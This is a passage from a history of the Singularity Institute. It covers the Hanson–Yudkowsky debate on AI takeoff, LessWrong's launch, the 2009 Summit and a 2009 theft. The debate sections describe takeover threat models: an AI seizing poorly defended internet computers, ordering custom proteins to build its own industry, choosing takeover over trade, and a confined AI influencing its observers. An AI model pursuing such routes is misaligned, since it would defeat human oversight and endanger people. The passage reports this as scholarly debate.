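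Hanson's example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals, decades before most people used them. The team was as well placed as any to pull far ahead of its competitors. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without displacing anyone. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

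Hanson then listed what affects the size of a leader's advantage. It grows when early wins help a competitor win again or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrinks when information leaks, rivals share standards, or firms need one another's products. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes don't cross between species. The pioneers of farming and industry gained a much smaller lead because their neighbours could copy them. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

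He used this to explain Engelbart's failure. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make people 20 percent better at intellectual work, but had overestimated tenfold how much of that work is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 percent, because the brain still has to come up with the ideas. A small team also gets most of its technology from outside. If it produces 1 percent of the progress it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 percent. Yudkowsky wrote that things would have been different if each mouse click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

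Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computers made an office worker only 10 percent more productive than one in 1950, even at building better computer tools. Yudkowsky replied that only gains that lead to further gains count. This explains well why the computer mouse did not lead to runaway progress, but it also sets a demanding standard for AI, because a machine that does half of the research still has to wait for people to do the other half.

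### Hanson's argument from economic growth

Hanson saw long periods of steady growth, broken by rare jumps to a faster rate. These jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. In an article for IEEE Spectrum that June, he had estimated that humanity's numbers or output doubled roughly every 250,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. If the pattern held, another jump was perhaps overdue. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month.

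That would be about 200 to 800 times as fast as today's growth. But Hanson expected the growth to spread across an economy of competing firms, as it had after the arrival of farming and industry, so it would not require anyone to take over the world. He put the chance that this pattern would not roughly continue at between a quarter and a half.

Yudkowsky distrusted projections that extended a trend after its causes had changed. Moore's law, for example, depends on engineers who think at human speed. He would be "downright indignant" if minds running a million times faster took over their work and progress did not speed up. He declined to estimate the new rate because he thought his theory supported only rough, qualitative conclusions.

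Hanson answered that thousands of researchers had tested the concepts of growth economics over decades, while Yudkowsky had invented his own. He also tried to derive a testable prediction from Yudkowsky's concepts. If changes to the process of improvement matter most, the great accelerations of the past should coincide with such changes, such as writing and science. Yet few early farmers could write, and what they wrote hardly helped them farm. Yudkowsky replied that such changes are rare, so most of history consists of ordinary inventions leading to others. His reply is reasonable, but it means that history can provide little evidence for his theory. Hanson asked why, in that case, anyone should expect the next such change to cause a speed-up.

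### An improver that redesigns itself

Yudkowsky's own case rested on a distinction between a process that makes improvements and the things it improves. Evolution produced cats and butterflies, but its products did not change how evolution itself worked, with rare exceptions such as the invention of sex. People built science and technology with brains that stayed much the same. An AI able to rewrite its own program would remove this separation. If it found a better way to store memories, for example, it could adopt that method and use its improved memory on the next problem. He called this recursive self-improvement.

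Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect sudden jumps. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as farming led to trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into the same process, as in the nuclear reactor he described in an earlier chapter. An insight makes a whole class of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. In recursion, these processes act on the machinery that does the thinking. He added "magic", meaning tricks that a smarter mind would find and we cannot foresee. This last reason is hard to dispute or to use as evidence.

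Self-improvement can also stall, and Yudkowsky gave two examples. A compiler, a program that translates and speeds up other programs, can be run on itself. Suppose that this makes it 20 percent faster, and that it uses the time saved to find more improvements at the same rate. The total gain after each round is:

20% → 24% → 24.8% → … → 25%

Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total gain never exceeds 25 percent. The other example was Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb, including rules for improving its rules, and became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But it ran out of useful changes to make to itself.

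Yudkowsky therefore expected a self-improving AI either to stop improving almost at once or to take off. He thought only "exactly the right law of diminishing returns" would produce growth at a pace people could follow, and that evolution showed returns need not diminish early. The human brain is only three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the one before it.

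An equation made up for illustration, which comes from neither man, shows what this claim requires. Let *I* be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and let it grow at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *I*^*a*

The exponent *a* measures how much present ability helps with further improvement. If *a* is 0, present ability does not help, and ability reaches 2 at time 1. If *a* is 1/2, it reaches 2.25 by then, and if *a* is 1, which gives ordinary compound growth, it reaches about 2.7. If *a* is 2, ability grows without limit as *t* approaches 1.

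In this simple model, moderate growth occurs across a wide range, since every value of *a* from 0 to 1 avoids both a standstill and an explosion. Yudkowsky could answer that compound growth with a doubling time of an hour would still overwhelm everyone, and that *a* could change as the machine does. The evidence from evolution doesn't settle the value of *a*. As Yudkowsky himself mentioned, intelligent designers might meet diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. The dispute is therefore partly about the value of *a* and partly about whether one project could keep its gains to itself, which *a* doesn't determine.

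Yudkowsky thought a slow start might not last, because an AI could suddenly get much more hardware by renting computers or taking over poorly defended ones on the internet. Hominid brains took about five million years to grow fivefold, whereas a program might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware in five minutes. Each later improvement to its code would run on all those machines.

### Brain emulation as a rival path

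Hanson thought the first human-level machines would probably be whole brain emulations, and guessed they were two to six decades away. Building one would not require understanding how intelligence works, as long as the copy of the brain was accurate enough. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 percent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first group to succeed would be at most about a year ahead of the others. It would cut costs by trying many small shortcuts and checking that the copy stayed sane, and would sell its emulated workers as soon as they were cheaper than people.

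Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, doubted that the winner would sell. If an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can run millions of them to improve emulation. He described the feedback with three quantities: *s*, the years of research done so far; *h*, the amount of hardware; and *e*, the number of researchers each unit of hardware can run. Research accumulates at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*, and *e* rises with *s*. With little hardware, diminishing returns may cancel each gain. With a lot of hardware, the same gain adds many more researchers. Shulman also thought a government would seize any firm that had such a technology.

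Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. He argued that a firm can't rent out a worker it is using itself, so even cheap emulations are not free to their owner, and that anyone else with money can invest in research too. Shulman answered that rivals without the secret would get far less research for the same money. Shulman's argument is stronger as long as the secret holds, but how long it would hold was one of their main disagreements.

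They also disagreed about what would happen to the copies. In Hanson's scenario, competition drives their wages down to the cost of running them, and a copy whose skills go out of date may lose its hardware. Shulman asked whether millions of identical programmers would accept this peacefully. He argued that if their owners could control them that well, a government could use the same control to take over the world. Hanson replied that many poor societies had accepted terrible inequality and early death without being totalitarian, and that owners could offer obsolete workers a cheap, slow retirement.

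### Knowledge against architecture

After Eurisko, Lenat worked on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky wrote that Lenat was wasting his life. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson pointed out that Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that programs learn slowly because they know so little, and that people overrate architecture, the basic design of the system. If Lenat was right, a clever new design would not be enough for a sudden takeoff, because the machine would still need a vast stock of knowledge. Hanson later argued similarly that New York works well because people got countless details right, not because somebody discovered a theory of cities.

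Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no real knowledge. It could store the statement that Paris is the capital of France, but if someone replaced all of Cyc's English words with random symbols, nothing in the system would connect those symbols to a city or a country. Hanson objected that the same treatment would ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation.

The evidence from later systems is mixed. In 2017 Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject after AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, surpassed earlier Go programs after training only against itself. Yudkowsky took it as support for simple, powerful designs, and Hanson replied that Go is a narrow task. Language models need enormous amounts of knowledge, as Lenat thought AI would, but they acquire it with a general method of learning from text rather than having staff type it in, as Cyc did.

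### Could one project keep its lead?

In "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned against describing new technologies as wars that one side has to win, because people who expect such a war stop sharing and start arming, which gives their rivals a reason to do the same. The economist James Miller, who also wrote a guest post, had described how the American and Chinese militaries might each take huge risks with emulations for fear that the other would win. Hanson wanted to know what made AI different from other large inventions, which had usually enriched many people without letting anyone conquer the rest.

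Yudkowsky distinguished three situations. In the first, progress is smooth enough that nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. In the second, progress is steeper, and a leader dominates unless the competitors share. In the third, there is a cliff, and whoever makes the next discovery can take over despite earlier sharing. He argued that people's expectations decide the outcome only in the second situation. He placed nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, in the second and AI in the third. He argued that an unfriendly AI that could gain 10 units of whatever it wanted by trading, or 1,000 by taking over, would take over.

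That follows if the AI has the option, but Hanson was asking why it would have it. Yudkowsky answered that AI projects had little in common and shared few of their results, and that people could not install an AI's improvements in their own brains. Even a group of AIs that traded with one another might therefore leave humanity out. He also thought small leads would matter more as research got faster. For emulated researchers running at 10,000 times human speed, a lead of 50 minutes amounts to almost a year of work.

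Hanson thought futurists habitually underestimate how much everyone depends on everyone else. In his view, even a very clever AI would need machines, materials and skills from many suppliers. When Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could order a few custom proteins by mail and use them to start building its own industry, Hanson marvelled at how much Yudkowsky expected a week-old machine to know.

"Permitted Possibilities and Locality" shows that Yudkowsky's theory allowed for more than one course of events. In his nightmare version, programmers with little insight into intelligence build a fast but crude mind that improves itself until it understands intelligence, and then takes off. He also described a machine that is good at many tasks but poor at redesigning itself. Its developers could improve it fairly smoothly, perhaps to average human ability. He considered this less likely but could not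 rule it out.

### The closing posts

By December Hanson was complaining that he still had not heard the central argument. In "What Core Argument?" he estimated that Yudkowsky's scenario required the AI's capability to double about 60 times in roughly a week, or once every three hours. Few AI researchers or growth economists would expect anything like it. He wrote that a model in which two things speed each other up can easily produce explosive growth if it omits everything that slows them down. Real economies have many such feedback loops, which usually combine to produce steady exponential growth.

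Yudkowsky replied in "What I Think, If Not Why", listing his positions mostly without reasons. He thought a well-designed mind would need much less data and computation than a person. He also said that a takeoff lasting two years would serve his argument as well as one lasting a week. The longer timescale makes his view much easier to believe, since 60 doublings in two years means one every 12 days, within the range Hanson expected for the whole economy. It also gives competitors far more time to catch up, so his case depends more on whether the leader can keep its secrets.

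Neither man persuaded the other, and a live debate in June 2011 did not settle the matter. When the institute published the posts as a free book, a reviewer for the economics website Econlib sided with Hanson, expecting that superintelligence, if it came at all, would arrive gradually and in a decentralised way. The reviewer was surprised that Hanson took the possibility of superintelligence so seriously.

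### How the positions look now

Yudkowsky later acknowledged that AI based on deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data, had scaled and generalised "much faster and earlier" than he had argued to Hanson. He also counted the success of sheer computing power against Hanson's reasons for expecting slow progress. But large companies made most of these gains by adding data, chips and engineers, well before any system could redesign itself unaided, which resembles the smooth course Yudkowsky had thought less likely.

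Yudkowsky also predicted that AI would take over the work of improving AI. The share of the work it does will not be enough to determine the value of *a*, because AI can take over a large share without speeding up the whole by much. The work left to people limits the total speed, as it did with Engelbart's team.

The argument about leaks is just as hard to settle from the size of a company's lead. If rivals can catch up within three months, that seems to fit Hanson's view that advances leak between competitors, but three months is a short lead only while progress is slow. If research sped up tenfold inside one company, three months of its work would equal two and a half years at today's pace.

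## Michael Vassar's first year as president, 2009

The institute changed leaders soon after Hanson and Yudkowsky finished their debate. Tyler Emerson left early in 2009, and on 16 February Michael Vassar introduced himself to supporters as president. He had already been taking over management for some weeks. In his announcement, MIRI's *Introducing Myself*, he asked volunteers, donors and aspiring researchers to contact him rather than Emerson.

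Vassar had degrees in biochemistry and business administration, and had worked at the US standards agency NIST and the insurance broker Aon before founding SirGroovy.com, which licensed music online. He had supported the institute since its founding and had played a major part in arranging matching funds for its 2007 fundraising challenge. He and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had also written an analysis of the risks of molecular manufacturing, which would build products molecule by molecule.

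Vassar planned to keep the Summit but wanted the institute to do more research and publish more of it. He named Yudkowsky's two chapters on catastrophic risk as the model. He also wanted to ask experts when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, and to give grants to promising scholars elsewhere. His example was Shane Legg, whose "Machine Super Intelligence" had won an academic prize from the institute's Canadian branch. The list of the year's papers and talks in *SIAI* doesn't include a survey of experts, so the institute probably did not finish one in 2009.

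### LessWrong

Overcoming Bias depended on two writers, but Yudkowsky wanted a site that many people could write for. He and Hanson first planned a sister site where readers would vote on posts and editors would promote the best ones to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as the front page. Someone registered lesswrong.com on 10 December 2008, and a test version opened on 26 February 2009, though ordinary members could not yet post. According to a notice that Timelines quotes, Yudkowsky had by then revised some of the plans with Hanson and Bostrom. He opened posting on 5 March. The two sites stayed separate, and each showed the other's five latest posts in its sidebar.

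LessWrong ran on the code of Reddit, a discussion site whose users vote on what others write. According to *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, members could publish a post once their comments had earned 20 upvotes, though an administrator could temporarily waive the rule. Someone with no academic position and no connection to the founders could therefore become an author by writing comments that other readers liked. Each reply appeared under the comment it answered, which kept separate arguments below a post from getting mixed up.

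Before the launch, some readers feared that voting would lower the quality of discussion. Others doubted that many people besides Hanson and Yudkowsky wanted to write full posts. Voting also favors what existing readers already value, and many of the first readers came from Yudkowsky's blog and mailing list. Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk, who both worked with the institute, wrote one of the earliest posts by anyone other than Hanson and Yudkowsky. They observed that diseases become more virulent where hygiene is poor, and asked whether the same is true of ideas that people pass on carelessly.

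According to LessWrong's history of the site, Yudkowsky hoped for a community that could sustain itself and keep producing new researchers, so that he could return from teaching reasoning to research on AI safety. Overcoming Bias relied on his regular posts, so it could not fill this role. His old posts became LessWrong's first material, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

LessWrong soon brought people to the institute, which called it "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" in its review of 2009. Many of the institute's visiting researchers had first heard of it on LessWrong. For the site's first two months, Yudkowsky asked members not to discuss the Singularity or AGI, because he didn't want those subjects to take over before the site had established itself.

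### The house in Santa Clara

The institute had taken its first summer interns in 2008. In summer 2009 it brought 15 LessWrong readers to a large house in Santa Clara, in the San Francisco Bay Area. One of them, a Swedish software developer, spent five weeks of his holiday there. He worked on the Summit's website, a forecasting tool and papers with Carl Shulman, and joined long discussions of decision theory.

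In December, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) made the arrangement permanent and invited people to apply at any time. The institute would cover room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but would not pay a stipend. Salamon wanted capable people who aspired to be rational and cared about existential risk, and she did not require a degree. She told people who doubted they were good enough to apply anyway, since "that kind of timidity destroys the world". Projects included decision theory, improving LessWrong's wiki and planning a popular book.

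Some LessWrong members questioned the terms. One asked why an organisation with such an ambitious aim was recruiting amateurs from a blog instead of experienced people from Google or Intel. Another said it would be difficult to take a month off work without pay. The terms favoured students and people without families to support, but they were what the institute could afford. In early 2011 the staff told GiveWell, in the conversation published by Open Philanthropy, that the whole programme cost about $15,000 a month. By then some fellows received $1,500 a month as well as their keep. Salamon earned $36,000 a year, Vassar $60,000 and Yudkowsky $80,000.

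Salamon and Shulman did much of the research that the institute presented in 2009. Salamon recruited the fellows and spoke on long-term AI forecasting at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico. Shulman wrote or co-wrote three of the four papers that the group took to two conferences on computing and philosophy. In July he presented "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions", so the institute was now working on the kind of international agreement that Bill Hibbard had found missing from the discussion at the first Summit.

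### A forecasting tool and a paper on machine ethics

The fourth conference paper accompanied The Uncertain Future, a website that helped people combine their own guesses about technology into one forecast. Rolf Nelson, Salamon, Rayhawk, Thomas McCabe and others had started the project in 2008. The site appeared around October 2009, and the institute announced a beta version on 12 December.

A person's separate guesses often contradict one another. Suppose a visitor believes that human-level AI by 2040 would require both fast enough computers and a working theory of intelligence. She gives the computers an 80 percent chance, and thinks that if they exist there is a 50 percent chance that someone will also have the theory. Her probability of AI by 2040 should then be:

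0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

If she had said 60 percent when asked directly, at least one of her three answers would have to change. The Uncertain Future was meant to expose such conflicts across many questions at once, using ranges of possible values instead of single figures.

The paper's title called for replacing "storytelling" with "heavy-tailed, high-dimensional probability distributions". A heavy-tailed distribution gives substantial probability to extreme outcomes, such as AI arriving far earlier or later than most people expect, and a high-dimensional one covers many uncertain quantities together. Yudkowsky had warned in his chapter on bias that added detail makes a story seem more likely, and the tool offered a way to avoid that mistake. But consistent answers can still be wrong. One visitor could be certain that AI will arrive in 2029 and another that it never will, without either contradicting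 themselves.

In October, Shulman and Nick Tarleton presented "Which Consequentialism? Machine Ethics and Moral Divergence", a paper on what a machine's goals should be. Some researchers had suggested building moral machines on consequentialist theories, which judge an act by its results. The paper argues that "consequentialism" covers a large family of theories that differ on what makes a result good, including whether to count pleasure or the satisfaction of desires, and whether to count people who do not exist yet.

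Whether a machine maximises total or average welfare can change which outcome it selects. Given a choice between a world of 10 people, each with a welfare of 9, and a world of 100 people, each with a welfare of 1, it selects the second if it maximises total welfare (100 against 90) and the first if it maximises average welfare (9 against 1).

People who profess one of these theories rarely follow it that far, because they also have ordinary human feelings and habits, which a machine built only to carry out the theory would lack. The paper concludes that machine ethics would have to draw on moral psychology, the study of how people make moral judgements. That fits Yudkowsky's view that no simple rule captures human values. The conclusion leaves open which human judgements, including prejudices, a machine should copy.

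### New York, October 2009

The fourth Singularity Summit, the first outside the Bay Area, took place on 3 and 4 October at the 92nd Street Y, a cultural centre in Manhattan. Myers (2009) reported in the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence* that more than 800 people attended and that a weekend ticket cost $498, about ten times what the institute had charged in 2007. Two London hedge fund managers told her they had flown in because the Singularity mattered to their long-term investments.

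Michael Anissimov, whom the institute had hired as media director early that year, helped Vassar organise the event. He had been its advocacy director in 2004, and he went on to co-organise every Summit until 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov* (Anissimov, Grognor and PeerInfinity). His promotional biography on World Transformed lists coverage of the institute during his tenure by the New York Times, NPR, Forbes and Playboy, and a front-page article in Time, but doesn't show how much of this was his doing. Later that month, Cobb (2009) interviewed both organisers for a podcast on subjects including public resistance to the Singularity.

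The press release, which the Lifeboat Foundation (2009) reposted, advertised experts on forecasting, venture capital, consciousness and life extension. The programme was as broad as in 2008, but the institute's own concerns were easier to find. Salamon gave the first talk, "Shaping the Intelligence Explosion", and the last, and Yudkowsky spoke on biases and giant risks. Vassar told Forbes that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world".

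In her closing talk, Salamon asked how much effort people should spend on finding out what matters before they act. Suppose that one of two projects does 10 units of good and the other does 1, and a donor cannot tell which is which. Choosing at random achieves 5.5 units on average, while knowing the answer achieves 10. Finding out is therefore worth 4.5 units, almost as much as the uninformed donation. In *Yet More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit*, a writer for the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group, said the talk was very nice, though he admitted he had worked on similar ideas.

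#### Chalmers, Hutter and Wolfram

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, came to the Singularity as an outsider. The New Atlantis (2009), a journal of technology and society whose blog was generally hostile to the movement, called his talk "far and away the best" of the first day. Chalmers later wrote that the invitation had prompted him to think further about the subject, and in 2010 he published a long paper on it, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis".

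In that paper he breaks Good's argument into steps. People will build an AI at about the human level. If they use a method they can extend, as programmers can improve a program, they will soon build a somewhat smarter AI, and Good's chain of ever better designers can begin. The extendible method matters because some ways of producing intelligence, such as having children, do not lead to ever smarter offspring. Chalmers allows that a disaster, a lack of motivation or a limit on intelligence could interrupt the sequence. He also considers confining new AIs to a simulated world until people know whether they are safe. But people have to observe an AI to learn anything from it, and a clever enough AI might use what they observe to influence them.

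Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who worked in Australia, spoke about designing intelligent agents from first principles. His best-known theory describes an ideal agent that considers every environment a computer program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run this agent, but the theory gives researchers an exact definition to debate.

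Peter de Blanc, one of the institute's visiting fellows, studied a difficulty with agents of this kind in a paper that year. He showed that, under certain assumptions, expected utility is undefined for an agent that considers all such environments and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be. A simplified case shows why. Suppose the agent gives a probability of 1/2 to a world that offers 2 units of value, 1/4 to one that offers 4, 1/8 to one that offers 8, and so on. Its expected value is:

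(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum has no limit, however unlikely the later worlds are. If several actions lead to sums like this, the agent has no way to choose between them. A cap on the value of any outcome avoids the problem, but then someone has to decide where to set it.

Stephen Wolfram, who had launched the search engine Wolfram Alpha that May, held a conversation with the science fiction writer Gregory Benford instead of giving a talk. Khan (2009) wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009*, a post for Discover magazine's website, that Wolfram did most of the talking and drew heavily on his book *A New Kind of Science*.

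#### Reactions

Khan's notes suggest that the audience was less credulous than outsiders supposed. The engineer Itamar Arel said that AGI might be only about ten years away and asked for a show of hands, and most people disagreed. Peter Thiel, the institute's largest donor, argued that technology had advanced less than economic forecasts assumed. He noted that science fiction writers in the 1950s had expected far more change, and that American median wages had hardly risen since 1973. Kurzweil argued the opposite, using charts of exponential growth. Khan said that he, like many others, went mostly to socialise.

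Forbes also quoted a Berkeley doctoral student in computer science who had not attended. He said that human-level AI was nowhere near and that none of his colleagues had ever mentioned the Singularity. The institute's difficulty in interesting academic researchers suggests that his experience was common.

Ari Schulman, who covered the weekend for The New Atlantis, made the most detailed criticisms. He thought Yudkowsky was condescending and disputed his account of why detail makes stories convincing. Schulman argued that people reasonably find an event more plausible when they hear what caused it. That may explain why people mistakenly judge a detailed story to be more probable, but it doesn't excuse the professional forecasters in Yudkowsky's chapter, who made the mistake when giving actual probabilities.

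Schulman also objected in The New Atlantis to Yudkowsky's complaint that the country spent millions on football and very little on threats to human existence. Schulman argued that people disagree about which threats are real, and that they settle such disagreements through politics because values are involved. This is a fair objection to leaving the decision to experts. Schulman added that a society that spent everything on survival would forget what it lived for, but Yudkowsky had complained only about the proportions.

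In his closing post, "The Revolution Will Be PowerPointed", Schulman wrote that the organisers had chosen the wrong format. Speakers gave short, dry lectures one after another, but people who had known one another only online wanted to talk. Many told him they were frustrated that they couldn't ask questions. He also noticed "celebrity worship", especially of Kurzweil, who had spent his first session commenting on other speakers from a pad of notes. "It is a movement," Schulman concluded, as quoted in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009), not a business, a science or an academic discipline. The fellowship programme supports his description, since it offered people plenty of company but little money.

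### The theft

In November an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that someone had been embezzling from the institute. It reported a loss of $118,803 for the year, more than the 2007 Summit had cost. The tax filing attributed the theft to "a contractor", but Timelines cites a later source that blamed two former employees. A police report from December put the loss at $51,000, so the institute probably found the rest afterwards.

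The institute would have ended the year with a surplus, but the theft seems to have consumed it. According to *SIAI*, the institute ran a larger Summit than in 2008 and started the fellowships while spending less overall. Its remaining assets would not have covered a year of operation. The stolen money would have funded the fellowship programme for almost eight months at its 2011 rate of spending.

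The institute went to court to recover the money and made Willey Labenz its chief compliance officer in December. Vassar wrote to supporters that the institute had trusted someone who took advantage of that trust. A member familiar with the institute's affairs later admitted on LessWrong that the financial controls had been inadequate. By 2011 only the president and the chief operating officer had full access to the accounts, while several others, including a board made up mostly of donors, could monitor them.

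### Karnofsky's criticism and the DeepMind meeting

The theft came up again in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he did not plan to recommend the institute to donors. He thought its arguments for its approach to AI were weak and saw a disconnect between its stated goals and its activities. He also questioned whether its staff had shown the superior rationality they seemed to claim, and he counted the loss of so much money in 2009 against them.

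Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, agreed that the institute had often explained itself badly and been poorly organised, but said its management had since improved. He defended teaching rationality as a way to find people who could work on AI risk. The recruits of 2009 are some evidence for this, but Karnofsky could fairly answer that bringing people to a house in Santa Clara was only a first step towards making AI safe.

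One of the Summit's largest effects on AI was helping DeepMind raise money. Shane Legg, whose work Vassar had praised in his first announcement, founded the AI company in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg and Hassabis spoke at that August's Summit in San Francisco and, according to the journalist Cade Metz in *Genius Makers* (2021), used the occasion to meet Thiel at a party at his house. Hassabis, a former chess prodigy, talked to him about chess instead of asking for money, and Thiel invited them back to present their plans. He became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Google bought the company in 2014.
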